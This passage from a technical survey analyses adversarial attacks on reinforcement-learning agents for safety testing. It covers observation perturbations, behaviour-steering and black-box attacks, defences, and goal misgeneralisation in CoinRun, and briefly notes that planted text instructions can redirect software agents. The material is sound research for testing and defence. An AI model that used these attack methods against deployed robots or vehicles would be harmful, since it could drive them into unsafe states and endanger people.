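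In CartPole, a small control task where an agent balances a pole using four readings and two actions, SA-RL and PA-AD did equal damage by the end of training. Their results differed in MountainCar, another small task, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With the same number of training steps, PA-AD reduced the agent's reward to −199.45, close to the worst possible score of −200, but SA-RL reduced it only to −128. The observation has just two coordinates, so the size of the search doesn't explain SA-RL's difficulty. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the sparse reward, which gives an attacker little information about whether it is making progress.

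Safety costs are often even sparser. If a competent agent never breaks its constraint in the attacker's early trials, every trial returns a cost of zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. A tester can first train the attacker on a margin, such as the one from signal temporal logic, but the final test should still count actual violations.

A trained attacker $\hat{\nu}$ belongs to the same set of permitted attackers as the strongest one, $\nu^*$, so

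$$V_c^{\pi\circ\hat{\nu}} \le V_c^{\pi\circ\nu^*}.$$

Apart from sampling error, the measured cost is therefore a lower bound on the highest expected cost an attacker could cause within the budget. If one attacker causes an expected cost of 12, a claimed limit of 5 is false, even if that attacker was crudely trained. An expected cost of 3 would not confirm the limit, because another attacker might still cause 12.

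Agents trained to resist attack show how loose the lower bound can be. One Ant agent, trained against SA-RL, kept a reward of 3,765 under a new SA-RL attacker but only 220 under PA-AD. Testing with PA-AD alone would not have been enough either, since a Hopper agent trained against PA-AD kept 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

An upper bound on lost reward has to come from a proof, such as Zhang and colleagues' 2020 theorem. Andam and colleagues report that the theorem's constant is wrong and replace $2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]R_{\max}$ with $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is again the largest reward for one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes an already loose bound about 1% looser. For most agents, the loss under the strongest attack therefore lies in a wide gap between the loss a trained attacker causes and the theorem's bound.

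## Steering the agent towards a chosen behaviour or goal

SA-RL and PA-AD train an attacker to maximise a number, such as lost reward or safety cost. Some attackers instead want the agent to behave in a particular way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, or drive to a particular shop. The car might lose little reward and never collide, so a tester who watched only reward and safety cost could miss the attack. However, the attack refutes a safety claim only if the claim rules out the chosen behaviour.

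### Three meanings of a changed goal

"Changing an agent's goal" can mean three things. An attacker can supply false observations that make the agent act as if it had another goal, without changing its policy. If the agent receives its goal as an input, such as a target position, the attacker can alter that input. The agent may also have learned the wrong goal in training, and an unfamiliar situation can expose this without any attacker.

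All three can look the same on video. To help tell them apart, the tester can run the agent in the same situation with clean inputs. The tester can also replay the attacker's recorded changes from a different starting position.

| Explanation | Clean inputs, same situation | Recorded changes, new start |
|---|---|---|
| False observations steer the agent | The agent returns to its trained behaviour | The chosen behaviour usually breaks down |
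| The agent receives a false goal | The agent pursues the original goal | The agent still reaches the false goal |
| The agent learned the wrong goal | The agent still pursues the wrong goal | There are no changes to replay |

The second check needs recorded perturbations because a live attacker can observe the new position and adapt. Even with recorded perturbations, the check is not conclusive, because some perturbations work on many different observations. Kos and Song found this when they reused one for ten frames.

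### Luring the agent to a chosen state

The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues aims to bring a game-playing agent to a chosen state within $H$ steps. It combines false observations with a plan:

1. A video prediction model, trained on recorded play, predicts the frame that a given sequence of actions will lead to.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target. It then samples new sequences that resemble those 400, and repeats the process several times.
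3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the game moves on, the attacker plans again from the new state, so one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack.

The prediction model needs no information about the agent, but Lin and colleagues used the agent's network to compute the perturbations in step 3.

They tested the attack on the same five Atari games they had used for their timed attack, from ten starting points in each game. To create a target, they saved the game, played $H$ random actions, recorded the resulting state and restored the saved game. In three games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

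These targets were reachable by construction, and Lin and colleagues did not choose them for their danger. The results therefore show that an attacker can control where an agent goes, but not that the attacker can take it out of a safe region. A safety tester would choose an unsafe target, which may be harder to reach because a trained agent avoids it. But the tester could accept any unsafe state, so the planner would not have to match one particular frame.

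The success rate is also hard to interpret. A trial succeeded if the distance between the final and target frames, divided by the "image resolution", was at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the agents' input, any two frames of 84 by 84 pixels pass this test. If they run from 0 to 255 and the resolution is the number of pixels, two frames can differ by 84 brightness levels at every pixel and still pass. On that scale, dividing by the side length instead would make the test much stricter. Lin and colleagues do not specify which they used, and they do not plot a success rate for undisturbed agents, which might reach some nearby targets anyway.

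Distance between images is a poor measure of danger, because a frame in which a ghost is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man looks almost the same as one in which she has just escaped.

### Learning the target from human preferences

A target frame cannot describe a behaviour such as "drive aggressively but don't crash". In 2025, Bai, Liu and colleagues published *RAT*, an attack for such cases. They argue that rewards are usually too generic to express complex safety requirements.

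In preference-based reinforcement learning, people watch pairs of short clips and pick the one closer to the behaviour they want. A network then learns a reward $\hat r$ that explains their choices, usually by assuming that they prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of the learned reward over each clip. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. The training raises the probability of the choices people actually made.

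RAT uses these preferences to train an "intention policy", which shows what the attacker wants the agent to do in each state. It also trains an adversary to produce false observations that bring the agent's actions closer to those of the intention policy, and adjusts how much weight each state has in that training. The adversary may still fail if the intention policy chooses an action that no permitted false observation can make the agent take.

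Bai and colleagues report that RAT induced specific behaviours in simulated robots more effectively than existing attacks. Attacks that only lower reward are weak baselines, because nothing in their training favours the chosen behaviour. A fairer test would give these baselines the same target. Yamabe and colleagues point out that RAT needs white-box access and three separate optimisation procedures, which make it demanding to run.

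A tester should not judge the final result by the learned reward, which can be wrong about behaviour the clips did not cover. An attack may therefore score well on that reward without breaking the designers' rule.

### Copying a demonstrated behaviour

The behaviour imitation attack (BIA), proposed by Yamabe and colleagues, replaces the preferences with demonstrations. Let $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ be the target behaviour and $\pi\circ\nu$, as before, the agent's behaviour under attacker $\nu$. The attacker then solves

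$$\min_\nu\; D(\pi\circ\nu,\ \pi_{\text{tgt}}),$$

where $D$ measures how much the two behaviours differ. To estimate this difference, Yamabe and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour under attack from the demonstrations. Its output $d(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, is high when a pair of state and action looks as if it came from the attacked agent. The discriminator maximises

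$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\big[\log d(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log(1-d(s,a))\big],$$

and the attacker receives a reward of $-\log d(s,a)$ at each step. (The printed algorithm has a minus sign between the two terms, which would teach the discriminator to label everything as attacked.)

Suppose a state-action pair is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the attacked runs. An ideal discriminator outputs $1/(1+3) = 0.25$, and the attacker receives a reward of about 1.39. If the pair is three times as common in the attacked runs, the output is 0.75 and the reward is only 0.29. The attacker therefore learns to make the agent produce more of the pairs that are underrepresented in its behaviour, until the two distributions match. Because the reward is always positive, the attacker may also gain just by prolonging episodes that could end early.

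Yamabe and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure $D$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker, who therefore needs no gradients from the agent, as in SA-RL. The attacker observes the agent's inputs and actions in their "black-box" setting, but only the inputs in their "no-box" setting, where the discriminator compares state transitions instead of state-action pairs. In both settings, the attacker must still be able to replace the agent's observations and train against the running agent.

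They tested BIA on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using five pairs of opposite tasks. For example, they trained an agent to open a window and then attacked it to make it close the window. The attack budget was 0.3 standard deviations per coordinate, at least twice the largest in Sun and colleagues' robot tests. The table gives the average reward for the attacker's task over 50 episodes. The target policy is an agent trained directly on that task, and SA-RL here maximises that task's reward.

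| Attacker's task | Target policy | Random noise | Targeted PGD | SA-RL | BIA, states and actions | BIA, states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 566 | 557 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 4,626 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 1,445 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 2,718 |
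| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 3,123 |

BIA did about as well as SA-RL in most tasks, although SA-RL had the reward function and BIA had only demonstrations. Targeted PGD had access to the agent's weights and the target policy, but it matched actions one step at a time and usually did much worse. Removing the actions from the demonstrations made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues explain that Meta-World's transitions have no randomness, so the change in state gives enough information about the action. Removing the actions could matter more in a more random environment.

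No attack came close to making the agent open the window, and making it open the drawer was also difficult. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between what the agent normally does and what the attacker wants. The rewards need careful interpretation, because random noise alone earned 1,069 for closing the drawer. The arm can earn a partial reward without completing the attacker's task, so a tester should also count completed tasks.

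The demonstrations used to test BIA were better than many attackers could supply. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that an attacker could perform the desired behaviour a few times, but in their experiments a policy fully trained on the attacker's task generated all 20 episodes. Cutting the number to four changed the results little, but it is still unclear how well the attack would work with clumsy human demonstrations. BIA is also less effective on image inputs, for the same reason as SA-RL.

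In a safety test, demonstrations are most useful when the forbidden behaviour is easy to show but hard to write as a formula. If a safety cost exists, maximising it directly is usually better. The discriminator rewards the attacker for copying the harmless parts of a demonstration as well as the violation, so a close match can still lack the step that breaks the rule.

### A defence that concentrates on early decisions

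Designers can't easily train an agent against every behaviour that an attacker might want. Yamabe and colleagues therefore make the agent's actions less sensitive to changes in its observations, whatever the target. They justify this with a bound. Let $K_t$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's clean and attacked action distributions at step $t$, and let $\bar R$ be the highest reward per step for the attacker's target. Then

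$$\text{attacker's gain} \le \bar R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_t \gamma^t K_t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of 0.02 at every step, an attacker can gain at most $20\bar R$. If rewards cannot be negative, the gain can never exceed $100\bar R$, so this bound restricts the attacker further. At a divergence of 0.5, the bound rises to $100\bar R$ and adds no restriction.

Their defence, time-discounted robust training (TDRT), penalises sensitivity during training and multiplies the penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Zhang and colleagues' older method, SA-PPO, applies the same kind of penalty equally at every step. When the attacker's goal was to close the window, the strongest attack earned a reward of 4,505 against an undefended agent, 485 against SA-PPO and 482 against TDRT. It still earned more than 4,000 against agents trained with either of two forms of adversarial training.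 Without an attack, TDRT agents earned on average 28.2% more reward on their original tasks than SA-PPO agents.

TDRT and SA-PPO were about equally robust on nine of the attacker's ten tasks. The exception was closing the drawer, where the strongest attack earned 4,860 against TDRT and only 4 against SA-PPO. TDRT therefore gave no protection in that task, although Yamabe and colleagues describe both defences as superior in all tasks. SA-PPO was robust there but lost substantial performance on the original task.

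Emphasizing early steps suits an attacker whose gains are discounted, and a wrong action early in an episode has more time to cause harm. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty at step 300 has only a twentieth of its initial weight, so a tester should separately check attacks that come late in the episode.

### One perturbation for every frame

Many robots learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict a human demonstrator's actions and uses no reward. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five types of cloned policy with universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every camera image. To find each pattern, they repeatedly summed the gradients of the policy's training loss over a set of demonstrations, took a step in the direction of the sum's sign and clipped the result to the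 budget. This search only pushes the policy away from the demonstrations, whereas the enchanting attack and BIA steer it towards a chosen behaviour.

The robot arm had to lift a cube, move a can to another bin, or fit a square nut onto a rod. The attacker altered the images from both the front and the wrist camera, changing each pixel by at most 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives success rates without and with the attack, each measured over 150 episodes.

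| Policy | How it selects an action | Cube | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | Predicts it directly | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of past images to predict a distribution | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | Scores sampled actions and takes the best | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | Turns random noise into actions in several steps | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
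| VQ-BeT | Predicts codes that stand for short action sequences | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit behaviour cloning was the most robust policy on the cube task, followed by diffusion policy and VQ-BeT. Results for the last two varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points, so they don't show which of the two is more robust. On the harder tasks, every policy that could otherwise do the task failed almost completely under attack. Implicit behaviour cloning's success rate fell little on those tasks only because it was already close to zero without an attack.

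Kalra and colleagues suggest that randomness in action selection protects implicit policies, and that training on many alternative actions gives implicit behaviour cloning redundancy. In diffusion policy, they suggest, the fixed perturbation can push every denoising step the same way. They did not test these explanations. The search for perturbations may also have been weaker against implicit policies, because it maximised their training losses and did not follow the whole procedure that selects an action. For implicit behaviour cloning, a perturbation can raise the training loss without changing which sampled action scores best. Attacking the selection procedure directly would help show whether the policies are robust or the search was weak.

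They also applied perturbations computed on one type of policy to the others. On the can task, a perturbation made for diffusion policy left vanilla behaviour cloning with a success rate of 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. VQ-BeT's success rate fell less, from 93% to 50%. On the cube task, the largest drop from such a transfer was 88%, in LSTM-GMM, but random noise alone reduced that policy's success rate from 95% to 41%.

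All these figures measure task failure. To find out whether the arm also left its safe region, a tester would have to record collisions, forces or forbidden positions.

### Goals supplied as an input

VQ-BeT can also take a goal as an input, but Kalra and colleagues altered only the camera images. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, chooses its action from the observation $s$ and a goal $g$, so one network can carry out many tasks. An attacker could instead replace $g$ with $g'$ and leave everything else unchanged.

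Suppose a robot arm places a cup within 1 cm of any goal position it receives. An attacker who shifts the goal by 5 cm makes the cup land 4 to 6 cm from the true goal. If the edge of the table is 3 cm from the true goal in that direction, the cup falls off. The policy has done what its designers trained it to do, and a more accurate policy would make the attack more reliable. Reducing the policy's sensitivity, as SA-PPO and TDRT do, doesn't solve this problem, because a policy that hardly responds to its goal is useless. A defence has to check the goal before the policy receives it, or impose limits that hold for every possible goal.

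Searching over false goals can be much simpler than searching over false observations. If the attacker can shift each of two goal coordinates by up to 5 cm in either direction, a grid with 0.5 cm spacing contains only $21 \times 21 = 441$ goals. A grid is not enough if the attacker can change the goal during the episode. For example, two goals may each be safe to reach from the starting position, while the direct route between them crosses a hazard. The attacker can wait until the robot approaches one and then switch to the other. To find such sequences, a tester can train an attacker like SA-RL's, but with false goals as its actions.

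Anyone making a safety claim needs to state separately who can set the agent's goal, how far an attacker can change it, and how often. Vision-language-action models and software agents receive goals as text, and instructions planted in that text can have an effect similar to changing the goal.

### Goals learned wrongly in training

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when nobody is interfering with it. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "collect the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour and the same reward.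 When the researchers moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent still navigated competently to the end and often missed the coin.

The agent's competence is important evidence that it has a different goal, because an agent that ran into the first enemy would also miss the coin, but through lack of skill. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent outperformed a baseline by 3.63% when the coin was elsewhere, even though it ran straight past the coin. The paper's simpler explanation is that the agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, so the higher score need not mean that it had learned to seek the coin.

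Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The 2023 paper also reports success with another agent, ACE, but ACE continued to learn in the test levels, though without reward, so its result does not apply to a fixed controller.

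The three CoinRun papers changed the test levels but did not search for the coin position that would cause the most failures. Lin and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, Yamabe and colleagues, and Kalra and colleagues all ran an adversarial search, but over the agent's observations. Random coin placement includes many easy cases, because an agent heading for the end of the level will collect some coins that happen to lie on its route. A tester who searched for positions just off that route could find a much higher failure rate without perturbing the agent's observations.

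## Attacks without access to the agent's internals

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients computed from the agent's weights. SA-RL and BIA do not, but they have to train against the running agent, which can take millions of steps. An outsider may have only a limited number of queries, another agent trained for the same task, or some recordings.

### Estimating gradients from queries

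An attacker who can send the agent any input and read its output can estimate a gradient by finite differences. The attacker queries the agent twice, once with one coordinate slightly above its original value and once with it the same amount below, then divides the difference in output by the distance between the two inputs. The two-input policy from earlier computes the score $2s_1 - 3s_2$. At $s = (0.10, 0.05)$, raising the first input by 0.001 gives a score of 0.052 and lowering it by 0.001 gives 0.048, so the slope is $0.004/0.002 = 2$. Two more queries give a slope of $-3$ for the second input. The attacker now knows which way to push each input without having seen the weights.

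This works only if the agent returns its score. If it returns only "left" or "right", all four queries return "left" and the estimated gradient is zero. Agents with continuous motor commands reveal more, because the command changes with the input.

For images, the method needs many queries. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an agent in the driving simulator TORCS and reported that the method needs 14,112 queries for one image of 84 by 84 pixels, two for each pixel. (Their network has 12 input channels, so treating every value separately would take 169,344.) To use fewer queries, they tested some random pixels first and then only the neighbours of pixels with a large gradient. This took about 1,200 to 6,000 queries per image and did similar damage. They also computed a single perturbation from the early frames of an episode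 and reused it on all later frames, which needs no further queries.

Another way to save queries is to change all coordinates at once, along a random direction $u$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(\delta + cu) - J(\delta - cu)}{2c}\,u .$$

Each estimate takes two queries, however many coordinates there are, but it can be badly wrong. For the two-input policy, $u = (1, 1)$ gives $(-1, -1)$, which has the wrong sign for the first input, and $u = (1, -1)$ gives $(5, -5)$. Their average is the true gradient, $(2, -3)$. With thousands of pixels, an attacker can try only a few of the possible directions, so the estimate is much rougher.

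In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) used this method on three world-action models, which are robot policies that learn to predict future images as well as actions. Before each new plan, the attacker sent the model one clean query and 16 altered ones to find the perturbation that changed the planned actions most. The attacker could change each pixel by about 8 of 255 brightness levels. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%.

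The query attack looks less impressive when compared with random noise, which was tested on the other two models. One of these succeeded in 98.1% of episodes without an attack, 71.0% under noise, 61.5% under the query attack and 49.2% under a white-box attack. Noise alone therefore had almost three quarters of the query attack's effect, although Li and colleagues call noise much weaker. The attack is also slow. In a variant with 32 altered queries, their prototype needed about 29 seconds for each plan, which is workable in a simulator but too long for a moving robot.

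### SEBA: querying the agent in advance

In *SEBA* (2025), Huang, Jin and colleagues make all the queries before the attack begins. They use them to train a network that later produces perturbations without consulting the agent. SEBA is for agents that act on images, and it has four parts:

- The generator receives a clean image and outputs a perturbation within the budget.
- The shadow critic estimates the agent's future reward when it receives altered images.
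- The discriminator learns to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less visible changes.
- The world model predicts the next image and reward, so that part of the training can use imagined steps.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the attacker runs the agent on altered images and fits the shadow critic $\hat{Q}$ to the rewards that follow. In the second, the attacker keeps the critic fixed and trains the generator $G$ to minimise the average of

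$$-\log D(s') + \lambda\,\hat{Q}(s', a), \qquad s' = s + G(s),$$

where $D(s')$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is clean, $a$ is the agent's action after receiving $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between hiding the attack and lowering the reward. A safety tester would instead train the critic on safety cost and reverse the sign of the second term.

The attacker can't differentiate through the agent, so the generator learns only from how the critic's estimate varies with the image. A critic trained on clean images would estimate how bad it is to actually be in the state the altered image shows. The usual critic attack on PPO agents has this weakness. SEBA's critic learns from altered images and the outcomes that followed, so it can recognise alterations that tend to precede low rewards. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained the critic on clean images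 instead, a simulated walking robot earned a reward of 118 under attack, compared with 36 under the full method and 944 without an attack.

The table gives average rewards on five simulated control tasks with image inputs. SimBA is a black-box search that sends the agent 400 queries before each decision. The attacks could again change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Task | No attack | PGD (white-box) | SimBA | SA-RL | SEBA |
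|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 272 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 3 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 5 | 332 | 1 |

SEBA did the most damage in every task, but this doesn't mean it beats white-box attacks in general. PGD did less damage than SimBA in four of the five tasks despite having the agent's gradients, so its search was probably poor. The white-box attack PA-AD did more damage than SEBA on each of three Atari games. In Pong, for example, PA-AD reduced the score from 21 to $-21$, while SEBA reduced it to 3.

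On the control tasks, training SEBA took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the agent, compared with 4 million of each for SA-RL. The world model reduces environment steps but not queries, because SEBA also queries the agent on four imagined images for every real one. Without the world model, SEBA needed 800,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries, and was about as strong. SimBA would use 120,000 queries in a single 300-step episode, so SEBA uses fewer in total over seven or more such episodes.

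Huang, Jin and colleagues also adapted SEBA to force one coordinate of the agent's motor command into a chosen range. Commands run from $-1$ to 1, and each target range was 0.2 wide. SEBA succeeded in 91.3% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the task, and PGD in 37.2% to 76.6%. They give no figure for the undisturbed agent, whose command might often fall in the range anyway. This version of the attack suits testing a claim that limits a command directly, such as a maximum steering angle, better than a claim about where the robot goes, because the other coordinates may compensate.

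### Copying the agent from its outputs

An attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the agent, compute perturbations from the surrogate's gradients, and apply them to the real agent. Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to reproduce the agent's Q-values. On TORCS, perturbations computed on this surrogate did more damage than those computed on another agent that had only learned the same task.

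In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), Chen, Guo and colleagues copy an agent using only states and the actions it takes in them. They first train a classifier to recognise from a sequence of actions which algorithm trained the agent. In Pong, the classifier identified every DQN agent. They then train a copy with the same algorithm, using a discriminator to make its behaviour match the original's. In CartPole, the copy of a PPO agent had almost the same action probabilities as the original in 97% of states.

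FGSM perturbations from these copies fooled Pong agents more often than perturbations from agents trained with other algorithms. The comparison doesn't show whether the copying helped or whether using the right algorithm was enough. The perturbations were also very large, at up to 0.15 per pixel. Kos and Song had found that random noise of up to 0.05 badly damaged a Pong agent's performance, so the test should have included random noise of the same size as the perturbations.

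### Transfer from an agent trained for the same task

An attacker who can't observe the target may still be able to train another agent for the same task and use it to compute perturbations. In 2017 experiments on Atari games, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations worked best on the agent for which they were computed, less well on another agent trained with the same algorithm, and least well on one trained with a different algorithm. The difference almost disappeared in most cases when the attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount. For instance, a fake ball is likely to fool any agent that has learned to play Pong.

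Success also depends on the direction of transfer. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, a 2020 paper, tested this on policies for the simulated Hopper robot. Harmful states found for a PPO policy also worked on an A2C policy in 98% of cases, and those found for a TRPO policy did so in 97%. States found for the A2C and TRPO policies worked on the PPO policy in only 13% and 23% of cases. A tester who tried only transfers to the PPO policy might conclude that attacks do not carry over between policies.

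It is less clear how much the choice of substitute matters. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker trained on recordings from one substitute agent did about as well in Pong and Qbert as one trained on recordings from two or three. But all the substitutes came from related actor-critic algorithms, so very different ones were not tested. Among the cloned robot policies of Kalra and colleagues, perturbations made for the same type of policy as the target were generally the strongest. Attacks transferred between the world-action models of Li and colleagues were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points less effective than direct attacks on the target.

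### Learning an attack from recordings of safe behaviour

An attacker who never queries the target can still train a surrogate from recordings. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained imitations of game-playing agents on as few as 1,000 demonstrations and tested whether perturbations made for an imitation changed the original agent's action. The attack of Fan and colleagues aims to make the agent violate its safety constraint, although the attacker isn't told what the constraint is. The attacker trains three models using 20 recorded safe episodes and a practice environment that matches the target's task and supplies its rewards.

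The first is a constraint score $\hat{c}$, which should be high for observations the designers would consider unsafe. The recordings contain no labelled violations, so the attacker trains a separate agent, the learner, to earn reward in the practice environment. The score network learns to output $-1$ for observations from the recordings and $+1$ for the learner's. If breaking the constraint earns more reward, the learner will tend to visit states that the safe agent avoids. The attacker then penalises the learner for high scores and repeats the process. Fan and colleagues used two rounds of 20 practice episodes each. The score may also reflect differences unrelated to safety, such as the learner's lack of skill.

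The second model, the surrogate policy $\hat{\pi}$, is the learner at the end of this process. It resembles the target only because both have learned the same task under similar constraints. The attacker never trains it to copy the target's actions.

The third is a dynamics model $f$, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. The attacker fits it to the recorded transitions.

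During the attack, the three models work together to choose each perturbation:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat{c}\Big(f\big(o_t,\ \hat{\pi}(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

The surrogate chooses an action for the false observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads, and the constraint score rates the result. With $u = o_t + \delta$ for the false observation, $\hat{a} = \hat{\pi}(u)$ for the surrogate's action and $\hat{o}_{t+1} = f(o_t, \hat{a})$ for the prediction, the chain rule gives

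$$\nabla_u \hat{c} = \Big(\frac{\partial \hat{\pi}}{\partial u}\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla \hat{c}(\hat{o}_{t+1}).$$

The factors, read from right to left, give the change in the next observation that would raise the score, the change in the action that would cause it, and the change in the false observation that would produce that action. The attacker takes 25 PGD steps along this gradient and sends the final false observation to the real agent.

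The dynamics model receives the clean observation $o_t$ because a false reading does not move the robot. Suppose $o$ is a car's distance to the left of the centre line, and the surrogate steers back towards the centre with $\hat{\pi}(u) = -2u$. The next position is $o + 0.1a$, and the score rises by 4 for each unit further left. The correct gradient is $4 \times 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.8$, so the attacker should report that the car is further right than it is, which makes it steer left. If the dynamics model also received the false position, the gradient would be $4 \times (1 - 0.2) = 3.2$. The attacker would then report a position further left, and the car would steer back towards the centre.

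### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four robot tasks and the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 conditions, it caused a higher mean safety cost than every baseline with the same access to the target, all of which used random perturbations. In seven of those 12, it also beat the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers, which had access to the target's own critics, so these critic-based attacks had missed stronger perturbations.

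Random noise did better in the other three conditions: Car-Run at a budget of 0.05, and Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10. The table helps to explain why. It gives mean costs at a budget of 0.10, including those for a version of the attack that uses the target's gradients instead of the surrogate's. The surrogate column comes from runs of 50 episodes and the others from runs of 20.

| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Attack through surrogate | Attack through target's gradients |
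|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On Drone-Run, the constraint score and dynamics model worked very well with the target's gradients, so the poor result probably comes from the surrogate. On Car-Circle, the surrogate was almost as good as the target. The constraint score also contributed a great deal, since replacing it with scores trained on shuffled labels reduced the cost in all four tasks, for example from 267.1 to 83.9 on Drone-Run, again with the target's gradients.

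At the Car-Run claim's budget of 0.05, the black-box attack raised the mean cost from 0.10 to 1.88, well within the limit of 5. Liu and colleagues' white-box attacks had raised it to about 184 on the same kind of agent at the same budget, even in shorter episodes. A tester who ran only the black-box attack could easily have accepted a false claim. At a budget of 0.20, the black-box attack raised the mean cost to 256.62, a violation on about 86% of the 300 steps.

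### Recordings from another agent

The attacker does not need recordings of the target. Fan and colleagues paired independently trained agents for the same task and used recordings of one to attack the other, in 33 combinations of agents and budget. The median resulting cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings. Attacks beat noise in 25 of the 33 combinations when they used another agent's recordings, and in 19 when they used the target's own. The attack's advantage over noise was therefore less consistent on this larger set of agents than in the main experiment.

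Changing the recordings can make a failed attack succeed. Violations are very rare in Car-Run, and the attacker could not learn a useful constraint score from the targets' own recordings. When it used another agent's recordings, the cost at a budget of 0.10 rose from 4.9 to 102.4 for one target and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another. A tester should therefore try several sets of recordings before concluding that the attack does not work.

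### A test on a physical robot

The physical target was a small wheeled robot that drove 300-step segments of an indoor track. With a budget of 0.1 on its encoded observations, the attack made it leave the track in 17 of 19 segments. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 segments with random noise and all 20 without an attack. Two simpler attacks, which used the same surrogate but only tried to change the action, made it leave the track in 10 of 25 segments in total.

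Five segments are a small control group. Even if noise caused an exit 30% of the time, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none in five segments. A second experiment, at a budget of 0.2, is more convincing. Noise caused no exits in 9 segments, while the attack with the target's gradients caused an exit in all 9.

The mean safety cost under the black-box attack was 65.2% of the steps in a segment. This mostly reflects early exits, because the median segment ended after 93 steps and every remaining step counts as a violation. The designers had trained the robot to limit speed violations, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack makes it leave the track than that it makes it drive too fast.

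The attacker in this test must already control the robot's perception software. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the attack transfers to a different task or to different dynamics, but *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) gives some reason to think it might. The attacker in that paper cannot use the target's environment and only eavesdrops on the target's actions and rewards, but can still do serious damage with proxy models trained on related tasks.

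### Safety claims that rely on secret weights

Keeping the weights secret can weaken an attack, but how much is hard to predict. On the physical robot, replacing the target's gradients with the surrogate's reduced the mean cost from 81.9% to 65.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In simulation, the same change made little difference on Car-Circle and a large one on Drone-Run. A developer who relies on secrecy should test the attack with both the target's gradients and a surrogate's, and should not assume that all surrogates will be weak because one was.

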